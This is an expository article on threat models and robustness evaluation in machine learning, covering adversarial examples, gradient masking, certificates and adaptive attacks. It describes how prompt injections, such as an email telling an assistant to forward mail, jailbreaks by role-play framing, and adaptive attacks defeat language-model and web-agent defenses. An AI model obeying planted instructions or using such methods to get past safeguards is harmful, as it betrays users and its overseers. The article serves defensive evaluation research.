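# Security by Obscurity and Missing Threat Models in Machine-Learning Robustness Evaluation

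## What a robustness claim says, and the assumptions behind it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep doing its job while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the system and counting how often they succeed. The resulting percentage depends on the attacks as well as the system. It means little until one knows which attacks were used, just as a car's crash-test score means little until one knows the speed and what the car hit.

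The classic attack is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, an attacker can change each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that an image classifier that labeled the original correctly now labels it guacamole. Malware authors use the same idea when they alter a malicious program until the detector passes it as harmless, while keeping it malicious.

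A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but answer when the user rewrites the request as a scene in a play.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party, and the person harmed is often the user. Suppose a person's email program has an AI assistant, and a stranger sends that person a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to the stranger's address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the instruction and follows it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so that text the model should only read can act as a command.

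A defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make attacks like these fail. Developers may train a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, clean up each input before it reaches the model, or put a second model in front to screen requests.

### Where the number comes from

Random testing is not enough to show that a system is robust, because an attacker searches for failures that random trials are likely to miss. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The tester therefore has to search for failures as an attacker would, which means choosing a system, an attacker, a set of tasks and a rule for success, and then counting how many attacks succeed.

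In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did this for nine published defenses of image classifiers. One was a network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. It was tested on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker knew the network in full and could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label. The network still labeled 47% of the images correctly under attack, which is its robust accuracy.

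The 47% depends on each of the four choices. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with many closely related classes, the same researchers used a stricter rule that required the attacker to force one particular wrong label, picked at random. They reasoned that calling a German shepherd a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

Robustness in language models is usually reported as an attack success rate, where a higher figure means a less robust model. The rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that count as successful. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, define its success rate as the number of times it goes off divided by the number of triggered inputs. Success is harder to measure for jailbreaks, because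 a judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, has to decide whether a paragraph of text is harmful.

### The threat model

All these choices depend on assumptions about the attacker, which security engineers write down as a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense and divides it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

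The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker may want any wrong label or one specific wrong label. A malware author wants only one kind of error, in which the detector labels a malicious file as harmless. NIST's taxonomy lists disrupting the service, corrupting its output and extracting private information as goals, and adds another for generative models, which is getting around the owner's restrictions on their use.

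Capabilities are what the attacker can access or change, and how much. In the cat photograph example, the attacker can change the pixels by up to ε. A jailbreak needs only query access, the ability to send inputs and receive outputs. Prompt injection needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to edit an email, document or web page that the model will later read. Stronger attackers can tamper with the training data or the model's parameters.

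Knowledge covers the model, the data behind it and the defense.

Carlini and colleagues give a reason for requiring all this that applies even to people with no interest in security. A scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. A reader learns nothing about a classifier from the bare statement "this classifier is robust". If the statement covers every attacker, it is trivially false of any classifier anyone could build, because an attacker without limits can flip bits in the network's weights or paint over the photograph. If it covers only the sort of attacker its author had in mind, nobody can refute it, because the author can respond to any successful attack by saying the claim never covered that attacker.

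A robustness claim that includes a threat model can be checked by others. Carlini and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a defense whose designers claim that it withstands changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, a measure of the overall size of a change. Anyone who fools the system with a change of size 1.4 has broken the defense. Someone who fools it with a change that is small by a different measure, such as the ℓ∞ norm (the largest shift in any one pixel), has found something useful but has not broken the defense, because the designers claimed nothing about such changes. Attackers must also keep to the stated limits, so Athalye and colleagues attacked each of the nine defenses they examined under the limits its own designers had stated.

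One successful attack within the threat model refutes a robustness claim, but no number of failed attacks proves it, because a better attack may exist. A robustness figure therefore measures how the system performed against the attacks that evaluators tried, and its worst-case performance may be much lower.

A precise threat model can still be unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for what real attackers do, but they defend studying them because a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an essay on the state of the field, doubt that even this defense carries over to language models. An altered photograph of a cat must still look like a cat, which limits what the attacker can change. Bomb instructions are harmful whatever the user typed to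 get them, so researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, and robustness claims then tend to become trivially false.

Rando and colleagues also give the opposing view that real attackers are unbounded, so by dropping artificial limits the field may have started working on the real problem. That is a fair reason not to limit the wording of the input, but it doesn't justify leaving out the rest of the threat model. An author can state the attacker's goal, knowledge and number of attempts as easily for a chatbot as for an image classifier.

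### White, black and grey boxes

Researchers describe how much an attacker knows with terms such as "white-box" and "black-box." A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The exact definitions vary by author. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data. Athalye and colleagues tested defenses against a white-box attacker who knew the network and the defense, but not the random choices that some defenses make while running.

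Black-box attackers vary more. They differ in whether they see the model's confidence in every label or only the top label, and in how often they may query the model, from hardly at all to without limit. *SoK* (Suya, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorted the literature by these assumptions. This led it to overturn a newer paper's claim to have beaten an older attack, because the claim failed when the comparison used a stronger version of the older attack suited to its own setting.

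"Grey-box" is the loosest of the three labels. Abad and colleagues define it as anything that is neither white nor black. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has the logs, the prompts and the record of the system's actions, but cannot see the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a grey-box evaluator can see some internals, including the activity of individual neurons, and can train the model further on their own data. A reader who isn't given a definition therefore cannot tell whether the attacker looked inside the model. The labels can also be wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that try to discover whether a given item was in the training data, warns that some work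 described as black-box is really grey-box.

None of the three labels specifies whether the attacker knows about the defense. Machine-learning papers call an attack "adaptive" if it is designed or tuned against the particular defense, treating this as a special effort. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude across the machine-learning pipeline, objects to this usage. Security research assumes by default that the attacker knows the defense, and the survey calls an attacker who does not "naïve".

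### Keys and designs

That default comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was referring to the material part of the system, its tables, code books and machines, and not to the key, which is the changeable setting that the correspondents share. An army that gives the same code book to many people can lose it whenever one of them goes into battle. Correspondents can memorize a key and can change it, although Kerckhoffs warned against counting on changing it in the middle of a long campaign.

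Kerckhoffs was also arguing with people who thought a cipher was good enough if it resisted attack for three or four hours, because battlefield orders are out of date by then. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. In present-day terms, they disagreed about how much time to allow the attacker in the threat model.

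In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon stated the principle in the form now known as Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system being used". He conceded that in practice the enemy often does not, but he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He also pointed out that if the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher is in use, one can count that choice as part of the key. A secret design is then a very small key. The enemy has only three types to try, whereas a simple substitution cipher, whose key is a reordering of the alphabet, has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys.

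Machine learning has few obvious equivalents of a cryptographic key. The closest is a random number that a defense draws afresh for each input, where the attacker may know the distribution but not the value drawn. Carlini and colleagues accept such secrets under certain conditions, but they think it is unreasonable to assume that the defense algorithm will stay secret, "even in black-box threat models". A network's architecture and the workings of a filter are part of the design in Kerckhoffs's sense, and if they leak, the developer cannot restore secrecy by picking a new number.

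### Secrecy in use and secrecy in testing

Security by obscurity is protection that depends on the attacker not knowing how the system works. People mostly use the phrase as a criticism, and it conflates whether a company should keep secret how a deployed defense works with whether someone testing that defense may assume the attacker doesn't know how it works.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to how a system is tested. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, in which everything except the key "should be considered public knowledge". A company can keep its design secret and still test it as though the design had leaked. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a well-built system may make its flaws harder to find, but they object to relying on that. How much secrecy helps a deployed AI system is a separate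 dispute.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows how a robustness result can depend on what the attacker knows. The researchers tested two attackers against the same regression model, which predicts a quantity. One knew everything about the model. The other lacked its training data and its prior (the assumptions the model starts from before it sees data) and used substitutes. When the goal was to shift the model's average prediction, the two did about equally well with weak attacks, but the less informed attacker fell far behind with stronger ones. When the goal was to distort the whole range of predictions, the less informed attacker failed at every strength. The researchers present this as the effect that security through obscurity can have. Publishing only the less informed attacker's results would make the model seem more robust than it is against someone who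 obtains the data and the prior.

One objection to assuming a fully informed attacker is that most real attackers know much less. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* calls the white-box scenario impractical. A claim restricted to less informed attackers is legitimate if its author states the restriction, but it is much weaker. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Shannon's reasoning supports their position where attackers have time and a motive to learn.

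In practice, the two kinds of secrecy overlap. Outside researchers who test a secret system have to start without knowing how it works, and Rando and colleagues complain that this stops them from running the adaptive attacks that would show how strong the defense is.

### What a claim can leave out

Omissions are common. In the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, authors almost never tested their defense against an attacker who knew about it, and almost never reported its running time or memory use. Imagine a paper announcing that a new defense cuts the success rate of prompt injections from 40% to 2%. Nothing in that sentence tells the reader:

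- which system the authors attacked, whether the bare model or the product with its filters, and in which version, given that developers update hosted models silently;
- what the attacker was trying to achieve;
- what the attacker could change, from a single email to every document the model reads;
- what the attacker knew about the model and, separately, about the defense;
- how hard the attacker tried, in attempts, computing time and money, and whether they revised the attack after watching it fail;
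- which tasks the authors used, and how they picked them;
- who or what judged success, and whether the 2% is a share of attempts or of tasks;
- what the defense costs in ordinary use, since a model that refuses every request will refuse every attack as well.

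## The gap between measured and true robustness

An author can state a complete threat model, keep to it, and still publish a robustness figure that is far too high because the attack was too weak to find some of the model's failures. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) formally defined this error and showed how to find a lower bound on its size.

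### True risk, measured risk and obscurity

Researchers usually judge a model by its average loss. They take a random sample of inputs x with correct labels y, give each of the model's answers a score ℓ that is higher for worse answers, and average the scores. This estimate is right on average, and it tends to get closer to the model's true average loss as the sample grows.

Adversarial risk is the average loss after an attacker has replaced every input with the worst version that the threat model permits. Write m for the model, θ for its parameters, and N(x) for the set of all inputs within the perturbation budget ε of x. The adversarial risk is then

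L(θ) = E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y) ],

where the maximum runs over every x′ in N(x), and E stands for the average over inputs and their labels. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L(θ) is the share of images that an attacker could get the model to mislabel with some permitted change. The true robust accuracy is 1 − L(θ).

Nobody can compute that maximum by brute force. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. If the attacker may shift each one by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the picture to check. Evaluators therefore run some attack f, a procedure that takes an image and returns one altered version of it, and they measure the loss on that version:

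L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ].

This is the quantity that papers report, usually in the form of an accuracy, 1 − L̂. Uesato and colleagues define the model's obscurity to the attack as the difference between the two risks:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

Any attack that stays within the budget gives a lower bound on the true risk. The altered image f(x) is one member of N(x), so its loss can't exceed the largest loss over all members. Since this holds for every image, it also holds for the average. A weak attack therefore makes the defense look more robust than it is. Testing on more images reduces the sampling error but doesn't reveal the failures that the attack misses on each image.

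An evaluator can use the same inequality to measure part of the obscurity. Suppose someone runs a stronger attack g on the same model. L̂(θ, g) is also a lower bound on the true risk, so L̂(θ, g) − L̂(θ, f) is a lower bound on the obscurity to f. If accuracy is 40 points lower under g than under f, then f missed at least 40 points' worth of failures.

### What stronger attacks found

PixelDefend, a defense for image classifiers, is based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses a generative model called PixelCNN to estimate how probable an image is, and alters each incoming image within a limit to make it more probable before the classifier labels it. Uesato and colleagues first repeated the kind of test PixelDefend's designers had used, building adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and then feeding them to the defended one. With a budget of ε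 = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the defended classifier labeled 75% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

They then attacked the whole system, including the purification step. Their method, SPSA, nudges all the pixels in random directions, measures how the output changes, and estimates from many such trials which way to move them. Accuracy fell below 10%. The measured risk rose from 0.25 to above 0.90, so the obscurity to the first attack was more than 0.65.

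The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers could run this attack on only 100 images, and their version of PixelDefend used a different purification routine from the original. But Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend by another method in the same year and reduced its accuracy to 9%. They give the designers' claim as 46%, not 75%, which makes the gap 37 points. Obscurity is a property of a model and an attack together, so two different first tests can leave different gaps even though the defense's true robustness is the same.

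Uesato and colleagues treated four other defenses in the same way:

| Defense | Data and budget | Accuracy in the weaker test | Accuracy in the stronger test | Minimum obscurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | under 10% | over 65 points |
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | under 1% | over 35 points |
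| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% | just under 47% | just over 0 |

The denoiser is a network trained to clean up an image before it reaches the classifier. It had won a competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attackers who did not know which defense they faced. Its designers also reported what they called a white-box test, but they had built the adversarial examples for it against the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues ran a standard attack on the denoiser and classifier as a single network and reduced accuracy from 75% to zero.

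PixelCNN failed in much the same way when used to detect adversarial images instead of repairing them. The detector rejects any image to which PixelCNN assigns too low a probability. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary photographs, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made without taking the detector into account. Uesato and colleagues then searched for images that would both fool the classifier and receive a high probability from PixelCNN. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of them, and PixelCNN rated them as more probable than the untouched photographs.

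Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, was the exception. SPSA alone was slightly weaker than the standard attack, leaving accuracy at 51% rather than 47%. SPSA fooled the network on only 0.2% of images where the standard attack had failed. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", since both attacks might have missed the same failures, but it is what one would expect if the network's true accuracy under attack were close to 47%.

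"Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" calls a model "transparent" if some efficient attack finds nearly all of its failures, and argues that designers should aim for transparency. Designers often can't tell in advance whether a new defense has adversarial examples, but they can much more easily judge whether the planned test would find any that exist. For instance, a test that attacks a different model from the one being evaluated probably wouldn't find them.

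A failed search for adversarial examples often reflects how much computation the attacker used, so examples that one search misses may still do harm if a more thorough search finds them. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier that labeled 75% of clean images correctly. ZOO, an older gradient-free attack, left its accuracy at 72% when it used 256 trial nudges per step, which would look like excellent robustness. With 8,192 nudges per step, the same attack reduced accuracy to 10%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues argue for this reason that threat models shouldn't put artificial limits on an attacker's computation. They don't consider a defense that takes ten seconds to break more robust than one that takes one second.

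### Gradient masking

The most common source of obscurity in image classifiers is gradient masking. White-box attacks usually follow the gradient, which shows how much slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower the model's loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in directions that raise the loss, moving the image back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside. A model masks its gradients if they don't help an attack find adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist.

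This effect is easy to produce, by accident or on purpose. For example, a classifier that gives "cat" 80% confidence and "dog" 20% can be changed to output 100% for its top choice and 0% for everything else. Every image gets the same label as before, so every adversarial example still works. But a slight change to a pixel now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow.

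Athalye and colleagues retested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on gradient masking that followed from the defense's own design. They call this "obfuscated gradients" and found three causes, each with a workaround.

Some defenses include a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker can run the defense normally and substitute a smooth approximation of that step only when calculating the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient calculation.

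Other defenses make random choices, so the gradient computed for one draw may be unreliable for the next. An attacker can instead average the gradient over many draws. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by sampling, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

A third group of defenses, including PixelDefend, runs the input through a long loop of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on the way back. The attacker can approximate the loop or rewrite the problem to avoid it.

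Athalye and colleagues used these methods to completely break six of the seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits. The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

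Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses, had made its network less robust. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which deliberately destroys the smoothness that gradients need. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The retest reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to withstand a strong one. The original results already suggested this weakness, since adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did.

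### Certificates

A certificate bounds the risk from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can make the model mislabel a particular image. If U is the share of test images for which no such proof is available, then

L̂(θ, f) ≤ L(θ) ≤ U.

Suppose an attack leaves a classifier with 60% accuracy and certificates cover 35% of the test images. The true robust accuracy on the full test set then lies between 35% and 60%. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) describes attacks and certificates as giving such upper and lower bounds, which are needed because exact robustness is intractable to compute for most practical models.

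Some certification methods calculate, layer by layer, how far a permitted change to the input could shift the network's output. Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image, often around a thousand, and combines the answers. Its guarantee is probabilistic, and each prediction takes far more computation than a normal one.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks alone, but they list serious limits. As of 2019, most certification methods worked only on networks designed for them, and the best uncertified defenses appeared robust to much larger changes than anyone could certify. A certificate also covers only the images checked, not new ones, so it guarantees less than a cryptographic proof. Schwinn and colleagues report that by 2025 most methods still had not scaled to large datasets. They also report that a wide gap usually remained between the bounds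 from attacks and proofs, which leaves an evaluator unable to tell whether the attack is weak or the proof is loose. They expect both problems to be worse for language models, which are much larger and take text as input.

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the altered image through the model, but a proof of robustness can be wrong if the verifier that produced it has a bug. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing framework, cites a benchmark called SoundnessBench that exposed bugs in three established neural-network verifiers.

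### Checking the test itself

Where certificates are missing or too loose, an evaluator can at least check that the attack behaves as a competent search should. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend several such checks, most of which follow directly from the definition of risk:

- More effort must not weaken the attack. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and evaluators should keep adding steps until the result stops improving.
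- A larger budget must not lower the success rate, since it includes every change that the smaller budget allowed.
- An unlimited budget must bring success on every image. An attacker who can change anything can turn the cat into a picture of a dog, so any classifier that seems to survive has survived only because the attack is broken.
- Attacks without gradients, or with less knowledge of the model, should not beat white-box attacks. If they do, the model is probably masking its gradients.
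- Random noise should not find adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.

Carlini and colleagues warn that an evaluation can pass every item on their checklist and still be unsound, and that some good defenses fail a few items. The checks detect symptoms of a weak attack, but an attack can miss most of a model's failures without showing any of those symptoms.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test. They plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they keep all of the defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate slightly altered versions of the image from versions altered by the full perturbation budget. The resulting two-class model certainly has adversarial examples within the budget. If the attack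 can't find one, there is no reason to trust it on the original defense. A random search on the same model shows whether the planted examples were too easy to find.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Defenses with a detector need a second version of the test, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the first by luck. In the second version, the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector flags. An evaluation that fails either version provides no evidence that the defense works, though the defense may still be good.

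The unlimited-budget check does not carry over to language models. It works for image classifiers because the tester knows in advance that a successful attack exists. Jailbreak attempts on chatbots usually have no input limit already, yet there may be no text that makes a given model comply. The search is also much harder. Schwinn and colleagues point out that text changes in discrete steps and that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. In early 2025, automated attacks usually fell well short of 100% success even against models with no added defense, and human jailbreakers did better. When an unrestricted attack on a chatbot failed, the tester could not tell whether the model was robust or the search was poor, though simple changes to attacks had already broken several language-model defenses that looked strong.

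They suggest planting a solution here too. A developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Because the trigger is known to exist, an attack that never extracts the key has missed it, and the test needs no judge. But an arbitrary trigger may be much harder to find than the flaws of a real chatbot, so an attack could fail this test and still be good at jailbreaks. Schwinn and colleagues accept the broader point that simplified tasks can stop resembling real threats.

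### Masking that standard tests still miss

Cases of gradient masking keep appearing, even though the problem is well known and evaluators have standard tools against it. One such tool is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found masking in models that had no defense. They trained six classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a paper ballot was marked or blank. Standard white-box attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, which kept some accuracy even under an unlimited budget. The gradient depends on the difference between the model's confidence and the correct answer. These networks' confidence was so close to 1 or 0 that the computer rounded it to exactly 1 or 0, which made the difference exactly zero. On one network, all 1,000 bubbles tested had a zero gradient at the attack's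 first step. They solved this by working from the network's raw scores, before the conversion to confidences.

A small error in measured robustness would matter when a classifier counts votes. Mahmood and colleagues work through a two-candidate race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the race blank. The attacker prints ballots on which the trailing candidate's empty bubble can register as marked. If every ballot carries the altered bubble, the alteration works 10% of the time, and 30% of voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway, the trailing candidate wins by half a point even though the classifier's robust accuracy is 90%. The researchers tested common research models, not any vendor's equipment, and printing and scanning weakened the attack considerably. Their most resilient models resisted every change too faint to see.

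Masking can also depend on chance. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, to train networks with identical settings but different random starting points. On CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes), a normal run scored 24.4% under a ten-step gradient attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while a run with masking scored 28.7% and 10.4%. Anyone choosing between the two networks by the faster ten-step attack would have picked the one with about half the accuracy under AutoAttack. With the researchers' default settings, seven of ten runs showed masking. AutoAttack exposed it mainly through its gradient-free component.

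AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a defense called "ensemble everything everywhere", which classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. When the defense's designers started from a blank image and ran an attack toward the label "cat", with no limit on the size of the changes, the result had cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were useful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then attacked a version of the model with a simpler rule for combining predictions, transferred the results to the real one, averaged over its randomness and ran more steps. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They used only 100 test images for each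 dataset, but the drops are far too large for sampling error to explain. All their techniques already existed, and the planted-example test would have revealed the problem, since the original evaluation passed it only 60% of the time.

In the first version of their report, a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found it. An attack gives a lower bound on risk only if the altered images lie within N(x), so the original break proved nothing about the claim. The figures above come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

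Defenses that purify images with a random process are especially hard to test. Many now use a diffusion model, which generates images from noise step by step, to remove an attacker's changes. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes much of the apparent robustness of these defenses to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each adversarial image only once. A real attacker may be able to resubmit the same image and have it purified with new randomness. If an image has an independent 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. *DiffBreak* reports that the defense collapses when tests account for randomness and resubmission.

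To get accurate gradients for a defense that uses a long chain of random steps, an attacker has to calculate back through the whole chain, and storing every intermediate result takes a prohibitive amount of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute these gradients within realistic memory limits. Before such methods existed, evaluators with ordinary hardware had to use approximate gradients, so their results might have overstated the defense's robustness.

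Evaluators can't rely on spotting a suspicious component to detect gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks with no component like JPEG compression. Talluri cites another form, in which one part of the attack's objective dominates the rest, and reports that an attack designed for it beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking across fixed models, randomized models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents. The screening tool in *AUTO-ART* was right about 92% of the image classifiers it flagged for masking, but that figure excludes any masked models it missed.

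## What the attacker knows and how hard it tries

Some of the evaluators described above weakened their attacks by aiming them at a network without its defense or by stopping the search early. In effect, they assumed an attacker who did not know about the defense or who would soon give up. A threat model should state what the attacker knows and how hard it tries, because each assumption can change the result by tens of percentage points.

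### Secrets a defense may keep

A defense can keep some information from the attacker without becoming security by obscurity, just as a cipher keeps its key secret. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for such a secret. The defender must have an efficient way to generate a new one if the old one leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it.

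Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", and a defense adds a hidden random vector to these scores before releasing them. An attacker with a copy of the undefended classifier knows to expect 2.0 and 1.0. If the defended system returns 2.7 and 0.6, the attacker can subtract the original scores to find the hidden vector, (0.7, −0.4).

If the defense adds the same vector to every output, that one query reveals the secret, and the attacker can subtract it from every later output. The defender can easily draw another vector, which meets the first condition, but the attacker can extract the replacement just as quickly. If the defense draws a new vector for each input, the attacker learns only a value no longer in use. Fresh randomness therefore meets both conditions, provided the attacker knows its distribution under the threat model. It may still protect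 very little, since Athalye and colleagues beat randomized defenses by averaging over many draws.

### Attackers who don't know about the defense

The weakest assumption about knowledge is that the attacker does not know about the defense. Carlini and colleagues call this the "zero-knowledge" threat model and regard withstanding such an attacker as the bare minimum. An unaware attacker looks for inputs that fool the undefended model. A defense can succeed by disrupting those inputs, even if many others fool the defended model. The PixelCNN detector, for example, did well only against attackers that did not take it into account.

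Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this weak attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against it. Carlini and colleagues write that the two now regret not making this purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper to justify testing against such a weak attacker.

Testing a defense against an attacker who doesn't know about it is still informative when the defense fails. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six jailbreak defenses on six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), using 100 jailbreaks from public sources. One defense blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it is suited to catching algorithmically optimized strings, which tend to look like gibberish. The public jailbreaks were fluent prose, and the filter caught none of them in 3,000 trials. Another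 defense, which monitors a conversation for accumulating signs of harm, failed to flag 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

Testing against a better-informed attacker is unnecessary to conclude that these defenses failed. But if the filter had caught all 100 jailbreaks, that would have been little evidence that it could catch the ones people would write after learning that it looks for improbable text.

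### Knowing the defense and learning by trial

An "adaptive" attacker may know how the defense works, or may adjust to it by trial and error without that knowledge. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which proposes a defense for groups of medical AI agents, tested these two advantages separately. The researchers wrote three attacks with full knowledge of the defense, one against each of its steps, and these succeeded in 3–14% of cases. They then tested an attacker who knew nothing about the defense but could rewrite a published attack up to five times after seeing the system's answers. This attacker succeeded in 27–35% of cases.

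The comparison is imperfect because the informed attacks were also weaker against the undefended system, succeeding in 19–52% of cases, compared with 54–84% for the other attacker. Still, a paper with only the first test could truthfully report that its defense withstood attackers who knew how it worked.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defenses for agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker controlled a pop-up on a page the agent visited and could revise it for up to ten rounds. It knew each defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its parameters. The researchers tested 10 defense configurations for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average in both groups.

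### How much effort evaluators make

Static evaluation takes the least effort. The evaluator collects attacks that worked against some earlier model, runs them against the defense, and counts how many succeed. These attacks aren't adapted to the defense, and the defense's designers may have used similar examples to build it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses using a small open-weight model and AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of tasks for AI agents with prompt injections planted in the material they read. Three defenses, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, did especially well against AgentDojo's built-in attacks. When the researchers switched to attacks that revised the injection based on each failure, attack success rates against these defenses rose to as high as 50%.

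A somewhat harder test is to run a published attack algorithm at its default settings. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers chose those settings by testing them on earlier defenses, so they may work badly on a new one. Evaluators may also be tempted to stop early because attacks can take a lot of compute. GCG, a gradient-based attack on language models, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

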